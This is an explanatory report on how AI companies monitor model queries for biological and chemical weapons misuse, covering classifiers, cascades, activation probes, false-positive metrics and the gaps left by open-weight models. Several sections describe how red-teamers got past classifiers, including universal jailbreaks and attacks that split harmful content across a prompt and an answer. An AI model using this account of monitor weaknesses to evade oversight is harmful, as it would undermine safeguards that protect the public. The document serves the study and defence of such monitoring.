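# Monitoring AI query logs for biological and chemical misuse: detection, alert thresholds and false positives

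## What query monitoring is and why operators do it

Query monitoring means scanning users' prompts to an AI model, and the model's answers, for signs of misuse. Companies that run capable models do it to catch fraud, hacking and, most seriously, attempts to make biological or chemical weapons. They usually also store the prompts and answers in a query log, along with account data such as time and network address.

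A vaccine researcher might ask a chatbot why a respiratory virus keeps failing to grow in a laboratory dish, but so might someone planning to cause harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists this kind of troubleshooting among the help it restricts for the general public. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September 2026 model, describes the checks applied to such requests.

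The first check can run before the model starts to answer. A classifier, a model that scores how likely text is to belong to a defined category, sorts the message by topic. A question about growing a virus scores high for biology, a question about tax returns scores low, and only high-scoring messages go on to closer inspection. In higher-risk settings, a second classifier tracks activity inside the model while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines the content. The system then resumes sending harmless text and blocks text that the check confirms as harmful.

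The operator then logs the prompt and its answer. Automated systems and human specialists can review them again, with more time and alongside the account's other queries.

### Refusing, blocking and reviewing

To a user, a refusal and a block look much the same because neither gives a useful answer, but they come from different mechanisms. A refusal comes from the model, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests or answer them only in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests on prompts from experienced attackers with relevant doctorates, who had tried to extract weapons-related or practical laboratory help. Training alone produced a safe response to 92.1% of the prompts, against 82.9% for the older model o3. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic. Some other safeguard has to catch the requests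 that training misses.

Separate software around the model does the blocking, and it can stop an answer that the model would otherwise have given. OpenAI deliberately trains the model and this software separately, so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information.

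Operators review logs and accounts later, and this review focuses more on the user than on the model's answer. A reviewer who finds a pattern can suspend the account, and in extreme cases the company may inform the police. Anthropic says its offline monitors perform better than its real-time classifiers because they don't have to return a verdict in moments or run cheaply, but that they can't intervene immediately and cover only the data the company has kept. Offline monitors also reveal innocent requests that the classifiers blocked and successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions.

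Checking a query after the model has answered it is useful only if one answer is not enough to do the damage, and operators believe it is not. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that AI would contribute to weapons mostly through slow processes that require repeated help, and it does not design its protections to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, by Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, reports a similar finding by OpenAI, which said the process would take weeks or months of questions. For GPT-5, OpenAI claimed that if harmful help got past the block, the company would find the user and respond before severe harm followed.

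That claim depends on the time scale, which is a matter of expert judgement. Anthropic lists the length of access a user would need among its open questions, and better models could shorten it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a customer of a covert reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. Faster drafting does not speed up laboratory work, but the planning that comes before it may no longer take weeks of conversation, which would leave reviewers less to notice and less time to notice it.

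### How to measure a monitor

Biology is hard to monitor because so much of it is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or work serves both legitimate science and weapons. Advice on growing a virus helps both a vaccine laboratory and a would-be attacker. Any monitor will therefore miss some harmful exchanges and flag some harmless ones, and four figures describe its performance. The examples in the table come from one invented test, in which specialists labelled 10 exchanges as harmful and 1,000 as harmless. The monitor flagged 8 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones.

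| Measure | Meaning | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly harmful | 8 of 28, or about 29% |
| Base rate | How common truly harmful cases are in all traffic | 10 of 1,010, or about 1% |

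This monitor flags only one in fifty harmless exchanges, but most of its alarms are false because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. People tend to confuse the false-positive rate (the share of harmless exchanges that are flagged) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

OpenAI published recall and precision for GPT-5's monitors. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The slower model, which classifies biology conversations as dangerous or not, had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a test that OpenAI had filled with borderline cases and attacks that had got past an earlier version. OpenAI chose high recall, accepting that the system would sometimes block safe uses. Neither precision figure applies to live traffic, where the base rate is different.

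### Why monitoring became standard in 2025

Anthropic said in May 2025 that all its models had until then run under baseline protections, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. With Claude Opus 4, it added wider monitoring and real-time classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger protection once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before.

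OpenAI followed within weeks. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, it said it expected coming models to reach the "High" level in its internal risk rules. Such a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach that level. OpenAI promised always-on detection across its products, with blocking, human review where necessary and suspension of accounts, because it did not think it acceptable to wait and see whether a biological attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough.

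ChatGPT agent, which can browse and carry out tasks, was the first release that OpenAI treated as High. In August, OpenAI also classified the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI ran its two-stage monitor on all of the model's traffic. Google DeepMind also added safeguards that year, after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the company's early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

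The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of research on AI risks, describes the evidence behind these decisions as mixed. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. Uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In a recent one, models without safeguards gave substantial help on harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used weaker models. Sceptics argue that a novice must still acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, none of which a chatbot can directly do for them.

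The classification is still partly precautionary. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High because the model passed the company's reference score on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. On that test, which covers tacit know-how, the model scored 63.3% before this adjustment and 90% after it; the reference score was 80%. Counting refusals is sensible because a model that declines to answer may well know the answer, but the resulting score is an upper limit on what the model can do. OpenAI adds that laboratory studies may yet change the conclusion.

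Anthropic wrote that tests of its 2025 models had clearly shown them to be well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Its safeguards on those models therefore concentrated on keeping known weapons away from novices. By September 2026, the company said it could not give the same assurance about its current models, because they can assist with complex scientific work and tests no longer settle whether they could help such a user. It has restricted a wide range of dual-use biology on recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5.

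OpenAI has not gone as far. A model reaches its "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests. The two companies do not necessarily disagree, because OpenAI's bar appears to be higher. OpenAI calls its test thresholds preliminary, and for three of the four it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

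Monitoring is harder when the concern includes experts, because a skilled user can give a plausible scientific reason for each question and never mention a weapon. Anthropic describes two research projects on toxins that its classifier largely did not impede. The classifier was working as intended, since its purpose is to keep novices from obtaining known weapons of catastrophic potential. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that operators also need information about the account and the institution, along with enough stored data to recognise misuse. The log is a second safeguard against misuse by novices, after blocking, but it may be the only place where a worrying pattern in an expert's queries appears.

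### What monitoring cannot see

Monitoring requires requests to pass through the operator's computers, but many models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after release, developers cannot monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. This admission carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, so refusal, blocking and review can all disappear, and the developer cannot recall the files.

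Tse and colleagues say that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they also point out that one person who strips the safeguards can pass the altered model to many others. Specialised software for biological design has even less protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

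Good monitoring can push users toward models the operator cannot monitor. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developers built a fallback to a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. In a separate case, an electronic warfare researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. When suspicious queries stop, the operator cannot tell from its own log whether the user has given up or switched to another model.

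When nobody can monitor a model, the remaining protections have to come before release or from outside AI altogether. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to set more conservative triggers in pre-release tests, because they will have little control afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends research on filtering weapons-related material out of training data, on removing dangerous knowledge from models in ways that are hard to reverse by retraining, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. DNA screening works whichever model the buyer used, and even if the buyer used none.

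Operators have a smaller gap in what they can monitor on their own systems. Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the operator does not keep their prompts and answers. OpenAI still screens this traffic for biological and chemical risk as it passes and can act on what it finds, but reviewers cannot read the conversations later. The covert platform for life scientists used a service of this type to hide its content from Anthropic.

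## Deciding what counts as a warning sign

A classifier needs defined categories, with examples of text that does and doesn't belong in each, because it can't apply an instruction such as "prevent weapons". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes this as teaching the classifier what is in and out of scope, which takes time and repeated tuning.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's staff and outside specialists first described who might attempt a biological attack, and with what motives, resources and skills. They traced the route each attacker might take to a weapon and marked the steps where the model could help. They based the topic categories on this analysis, so their choice of attackers shaped what the monitor would flag.

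### Whom the operator fears

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the safety rules of six of the industry body's members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rules determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, not which queries to flag, but they show whose misuse each company was worried about in May 2025. All six were concerned about a model giving significant help to people with limited scientific expertise. The Forum found no full consensus on more skilled users, although several companies had separate levels for experts or state programmes.

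Even the word "novice" has no standard definition. OpenAI's novice has a basic relevant technical background and is similar to Microsoft's "medium-skilled actor", who has an education in science or engineering. Microsoft has a "low-skilled actor" below that. Anthropic also assumes that the attacker has funding and up to a year to work.

A monitor aimed at novices copying known weapons can be fairly narrow. It has to recognise a limited set of agents and the instructions for making them, but it need not flag most professional research. In June 2025, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke told reporters that he worried more about people replicating known threats than about entirely new ones, according to Fortune.

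Someone with laboratory training is harder to pick out because they can skip the beginner's questions. They ask the same things as their colleagues, such as why an experiment failed or how to change an organism's properties. To catch them, a monitor must cover techniques that thousands of legitimate scientists use. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it decided to cover experts working with known threats, although its High threshold concerned only novices.

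Some evidence supported that decision. OpenAI had seven specialists each spend three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the agent's errors could set even semi-experienced users back by months. These were seven opinions rather than a measurement of risk, and the specialists also worried about resourceful, persistent novices. But their findings suggest that a monitor built only around novices would have missed some of the people the agent helped most.

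A state programme has its own experts and laboratories, so it may use a model mainly to speed up routine research, and its queries may reveal very little. The institution's name is also a weak signal. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that flagged every user at such an institution would mostly flag harmless work.

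What counts as a warning sign depends on which attackers a developer wants to stop. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 go beyond the earlier focus on novices and block a large fraction of dual-use queries in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Blocked biology requests may go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic calls the restrictions intentionally broad and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. The restrictions cover more potential attackers but also affect a great many scientists.

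For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI considers threats from lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent combined with specialised biology software may have capabilities that neither shows when tested alone. The agent's commands to that software may reveal more than the user's original request, so the operator has to screen both. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent scanned calls to external tools as well as users' messages and final answers.

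### Published categories

OpenAI sorts biological content into three main levels, which Teran compares to the colours of a traffic light.

| Level | What it covers | How ChatGPT agent should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponisation (red) | Help associated with real weapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting round checks on DNA orders | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use (yellow) | Help that makes a meaningful difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | Give no detailed, actionable help |
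| Low-risk dual use (green) | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to do experiments or acquire materials | Usually answer |

In the earlier example of the researcher whose virus won't grow, a general account of how viruses reproduce is low-risk, while specific advice on rescuing the experiment may be high-risk dual use. If the researcher asks for help hiding a DNA order from the supplier's checks, the request moves to the top level. All three exchanges concern the same virus, so a classifier has to assess what the answer would enable someone to do, rather than only recognise the virus's name.

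The middle level applies regardless of the user's purpose, and OpenAI says it can include work on vaccines and medicines. This means the classifier doesn't have to infer motives, but the category will contain legitimate research.

"Meaningful" help is also hard to define, because it depends on what the user could have found elsewhere. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, OpenAI measured a model's contribution against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time. A fixed year stops the standard from loosening as other tools improve, but it becomes less realistic over time. The companies chose these baselines for testing models, but anyone labelling examples for a classifier also has to choose one, because an answer that would have been a real help in 2021 may now be available from several free sources.

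The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) is a taxonomy of safeguards, so it does not grade queries as OpenAI does. It does describe what monitoring might look for:

- words and patterns related to dangerous pathogens or toxins;
- the key steps in developing a weapon;
- a user's behaviour over time, such as repeated probing for sensitive information.

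A single exchange can reveal a topic or a step, but repeated probing is visible only across several exchanges. The Forum acknowledges that it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without flagging harmless research or intruding on privacy. Its taxonomy covers only severe, large-scale harm, so it would exclude a plan to poison one person.

Outsiders can compare these headings but can't check exactly where a company sets the boundaries. OpenAI built its current safeguards around three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It showed them to selected third parties for feedback but otherwise keeps them private because they could help an attacker. That is reasonable, but it hides the part of the taxonomy that is hardest to get right. OpenAI had biology experts settle the boundaries in its test of ChatGPT agent's monitor by labelling every example by hand and cross-checking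 their judgements.

### Stages of a weapons effort

Reviewers can sort a query by severity or by the stage of a weapons effort it would serve. In a December 2024 brief on testing models, the Frontier Model Forum used six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. OpenAI used five for its own tests: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

The lists divide the work differently, but for monitoring, most of it fits under four broad labels: acquiring materials, producing an agent, modifying it and delivering it. Delivery includes aerosolisation (turning a substance into fine airborne particles). The Forum's "amplify" stage doesn't fit, because it can involve no biology. The Forum's example is a social engineering campaign that increases an attack's effect on society without changing the physical harm. A classifier that detects only biological content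 could miss such a campaign.

OpenAI calls a step in the process critical if an attacker who fails at it will be badly delayed or give up, if several types of attacker have to complete it, and if AI can play a central part. Semi-critical steps are common and AI can help with them, but some attackers can skip them. This distinction gives the operator a reason to concentrate on a few steps instead of treating every mention of a pathogen alike.

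A reviewer can usually learn more from questions that span several stages of making a weapon than from the same number of questions about one stage. Scientists specialise, so a virologist may spend weeks asking about growing cells, and an engineer who designs inhalers may ask about airborne particles every day. Someone making a weapon has to complete every stage and, without a team, may need help with several. OpenAI expects a novice to need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps".

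Suppose 10,000 users discuss biology in a month. Of these, 200 ask about growing microbes in quantity and 100 ask about airborne particles. If the two interests were unrelated, about two users would ask about both. The actual overlap would be larger because the interests are related. A team developing an inhaled vaccine, for example, would have both. The overlap would probably still be much smaller than either group, so a reviewer could examine it more closely.

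This argument rests on how scientists divide their work, not on measurements of live traffic. It also has exceptions, because a biodefence laboratory, a safety officer or a student on a survey course may ask about every stage for legitimate reasons. Many questions about one stage can still be worrying if the user keeps rephrasing a request the model has refused. The operator can combine the stages into a score for each account only if it can link that account's conversations.

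More capable models may bring the stages closer together. Two virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for about ten hours and found that they could "stack" tasks more effectively than with earlier models. One interaction could cover background knowledge, experimental design, protocols and practical help. Monitoring could then detect several stages at once, but the user would receive more help before anyone reviewed the account.

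### How chemistry differs from biology

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides an internationally agreed list of chemicals, divided into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, apart from small amounts for purposes such as research. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable list, although countries keep their own lists of dangerous pathogens. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls, lists both chemicals and biological agents.

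The schedules give an operator a defensible starting point, especially for Schedule 1, where legitimate questions about production should be rare. They are much less useful for precursors, the ingredients used to make another chemical. Many precursors are used on a large scale in industry to make products such as plastics and pesticides. A plant engineer may ask every week about buying, storing and scaling up production of the same precursor. An operator can learn little about that user from the chemical's name, so the classifier has to account for the quantity, the other materials involved and the product the user wants to make.

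A monitor that relied on the schedules would also miss unlisted chemicals. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon is broader than its lists. It covers any toxic chemical unless the holder intends it for a permitted use and the type and amount fit that use. The schedules can also lag behind events. Attackers used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the treaty's members did not agree to add agents of that family until November 2019.

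Quantity is a more useful warning sign for chemical misuse than for biological misuse. Many biological agents reproduce, so an attacker can grow a large amount from a small sample, but a chemical attacker has to make or buy the full amount. Questions about bulk purchases or larger batches can therefore be informative, but operators need to account for the many people in manufacturing who ask them for legitimate reasons.

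Toxins are poisons that living things produce, so they belong to both biology and chemistry. They don't reproduce, which puts them outside OpenAI's 2025 definition of high-risk dual-use biology, because that definition covers self-replicating agents. However, the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra do mention toxins. Anthropic points out that several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and that doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines and muscle spasms.

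People ask about ordinary poisons for different reasons and need different responses. A parent whose child has just swallowed a cleaning product needs to know immediately whether it is dangerous. A person considering suicide needs support, not an investigation into terrorism. A crime writer may want a poison that a fictional detective would overlook. None of them is building a weapon of mass destruction, so an operator should keep separate categories for self-harm and for violence against individuals, and reserve the chemical weapons category for signs of larger-scale harm. A single message will sometimes not show which category applies, because any of these people could ask about a lethal dose.

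Operators have published less evidence about chemistry than about biology. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because a biological attack could be more severe, and it uses the results as an indicator for the combined biological and chemical category. This ranking is sensible, but a test of virology troubleshooting is weak evidence of how much a model could help a chemist.

### What stated intent is worth

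The simplest warning sign would be a user who admits to wanting a weapon. Such admissions are probably rare, since they invite a refusal and possibly a call to the police. Anthropic says that openly malicious users are often not very sophisticated.

An admission of harmful intent is worth investigating because it may come from an unsophisticated user. These users depend most on the model's help, and the narrower classifiers were designed to stop them. But novelists, people making jokes and people testing the safeguards can type the same words, so an admission doesn't prove intent, and the lack of one is almost no evidence either way.

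A stated good purpose deserves even less weight, because anyone can type it. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports Anthropic's view that bad actors present dangerous requests as ordinary research. They can cite many real reasons for such work in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxins in snake venom. The virus grant application that Claude Opus 5 drafted got past the classifiers because it focused explicitly on weakening the virus, although the same findings could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus.

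Users can also be sincerely mistaken about the purpose of their work. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and Anthropic notes that most believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion into an inner circle. Before that promotion, such a scientist could have sincerely told a chatbot that the work was defensive, and the operator would have learned nothing from this about the programme's purpose.

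OpenAI's categories partly avoid the problem of judging intent by focusing on the task. Few people have an honest reason to defeat checks on DNA orders, so a request for help with this is suspicious whatever explanation the user gives. An operator can separately verify exceptions, such as specialists hired to test those checks. For dual-use work, intent still matters when someone reviews the account, and OpenAI may act if it sees signs of malice or a pattern of escalation towards harm.

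Concealment can be a warning sign. One researcher in Anthropic's case studies told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. But scientists also hide details to protect unpublished results or commercial secrets, so a reviewer would need to find out who the user was hiding the information from and why.

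## Screening single exchanges

Once an operator has defined its categories, it needs software that can apply them to every exchange without noticeably delaying the answer. The simplest tool is a list of forbidden words, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. A list of pathogen names would flag a nurse asking about a vaccine and a student writing a history essay. It would miss a dangerous request that used none of the listed words or was in a language the list did not cover. It would also miss most follow-up questions, such as "What should I change?" after ten minutes of discussing a failed experiment, because they contain only ordinary words.

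Related words can appear in both allowed and forbidden requests. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude may give a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. A classifier learns this distinction from examples.

### Building a classifier from written rules

Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, a document that sets out allowed and forbidden classes of content in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a rule that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals.

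The classifier then needs many labelled examples, but real requests for help with a weapon are rare. Anthropic therefore has Claude write prompts and answers for every class in the constitution, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic translates these examples into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in unusual forms.

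The allowed examples matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained on text that mentions toxins only in forbidden examples might learn to flag every mention of a toxin. Harmless questions about toxins teach it the boundary between allowed and forbidden text. Anthropic also adds a fixed set of ordinary queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms further. To move the boundary or cover a new kind of attack, the company can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

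Claude's synthetic examples may not match how real users write. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the second version of the system, suggests that training data closer to live traffic could produce better classifiers.

The 2025 version used two classifiers, one to score the prompt and one to score Claude's answer token by token as it was produced (a token is a word or part of a word). The system blocked the exchange if either score crossed a threshold. Partial answers are harder to score than complete ones, because an answer may begin with textbook background and become specific only in its fourth paragraph. But waiting for the complete answer would delay every user, including the great majority who ask about unrelated topics.

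### What the 2025 version achieved

Anthropic first built a prototype and invited outsiders to break it. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across most forbidden questions in a field. Operators worry most about this kind of jailbreak because a weapons effort requires many answers. Nobody found a technique that worked on all ten test questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless queries and was expensive to run.

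Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of these attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%.

Anthropic measured the 0.38-point increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic could not statistically distinguish it from zero. The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks, whereas a human attacker can learn from each failure and try again. In a public demonstration in February 2025, participants took five days to get past the classifiers on all eight questions about chemical weapons. One entry used a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker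 would not have, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the demonstration.

### Judging the prompt and answer together

Later testing exposed a flaw in scoring the prompt and the answer separately. Some attacks exploited it with exchanges in which neither half looked harmful without the other. For example, "Raise the temperature and repeat" is harmless advice about baking bread, but it could be harmful in answer to a different question.

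Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring as the answer arrives, based on the prompt and the answer so far. Their standard prompt classifier could do this without special training. In their comparison, the exchange classifier also replaced the old answer classifier.

Human testers attacked both designs with eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained harmful answers to more than five of the eight. An answer counted as harmful if it was at least half as detailed, on a scoring rubric, as an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, a little under half the rate. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run because it used a larger model to score the answers.

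Disguising a request can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attack techniques to a test of graduate-level science questions and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive unreliable advice. The researchers were only slightly reassured by this, because the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find a technique that reduces accuracy even less.

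### Why the first stage of a cascade can over-flag

Few exchanges involve weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. A cascade runs a small classifier on every exchange and a large one only on those the small one flags.

The lightweight first-stage classifier can raise many false alarms without blocking anyone, because its alarms only send exchanges to a second stage for checking. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their finished cascade on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the working service. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second stage would therefore clear more than 99% of the escalated exchanges, and those users would receive their answers.

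A two-stage cascade cannot catch a harmful exchange that its first stage misses, because the second stage examines only what the first escalates. Suppose that 100 harmful exchanges arrive, the first stage escalates 98 and the second catches 90% of those. The system stops about 88, and no improvement to the second stage could raise the total above 98. Designers therefore set the first threshold low, to miss as few harmful exchanges as possible, and rely on the second stage to filter out false positives. Cunningham and colleagues set their first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from their internal attacks.

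Their first cascade used two language models, the smaller about a third of the size and cost of the larger. About 10% of traffic reached the larger model. The cascade, a newer model and more efficient software together cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

The small classifier, which ran first, accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. Screening 100 exchanges with it cost as much as about 33 runs of the large classifier, which ran only 10 times per 100 exchanges. Making the system much cheaper therefore required a first stage that cost almost nothing.

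### Activation probes

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer of its processing. It normally uses them to choose the next token and then discards them. An activation probe uses them to calculate how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe requires very little extra computation.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates its score for each token as follows:

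score = σ(w · a + b)

Here, *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is the list of weights the probe learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

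A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm at any of the thousands of tokens in a long answer. To reduce false alarms, the researchers changed the probe's training in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger a flag, and they changed how much each token counted towards the training error.

The second change addresses the fact that each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score the exchange partway through. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, because half of the examples containing it are labelled harmful. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to tokens with high scores. The probe then incurred little penalty for scoring the harmless opening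 low, but a heavy penalty for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Each change improved the probe on its own, and the two together worked best.

The team compared the probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the best probe, which used activations from every layer. It outperformed the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

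However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. These false alarms mainly affect scientists and students, so an average over all traffic can hide them. They are also another reason to use a probe as a first stage, where a false alarm only leads to a closer check.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can shape a model's wording more easily than its activations. The different pattern of mistakes is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. An attacker who knows about the probe could also try to evade it.

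### The finished 2026 system

The finished system runs a linear probe on all traffic. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a text classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. They found no single attack that drew out answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table compares the four designs Cunningham and colleagues tested.

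| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

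The clearest result is that the final system needs about an eighth as much computing as the cascade without probes. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 itself uses.

The improvement in security is harder to judge because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the system with the added probe, but the two-classifier cascade's rate would have produced only one or two, so this result does not show that the probe made the system safer. The pooled results for the three newer designs are stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the older design's rate. This comparison is still rough because the designs protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. Expert attackers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks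 against the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The evidence suggests that the 2026 system is far cheaper than its predecessor and refuses somewhat less. In the paper's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of live queries and the new one 0.05%, a drop of about a third, with both rates below one query in a thousand. Anthropic describes the drop as 87%, but that figure starts from 0.38%, the uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations in 2025. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade without probes.

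### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage for ChatGPT agent was a topic classifier that checked only whether the content was about biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm. If the content was about biology, a reasoning model compared the answer with OpenAI's categories and determined whether the user could see it.

Sorting by topic is simple, because people can agree on whether a message concerns biology much more easily than on whether it is dangerous. An attacker also has to hide the whole subject to avoid escalation. But every biology student's homework goes to the slower reasoning model too, so this approach is practical only if biology makes up a modest share of traffic and the operator is willing to pay to run that model on all of it.

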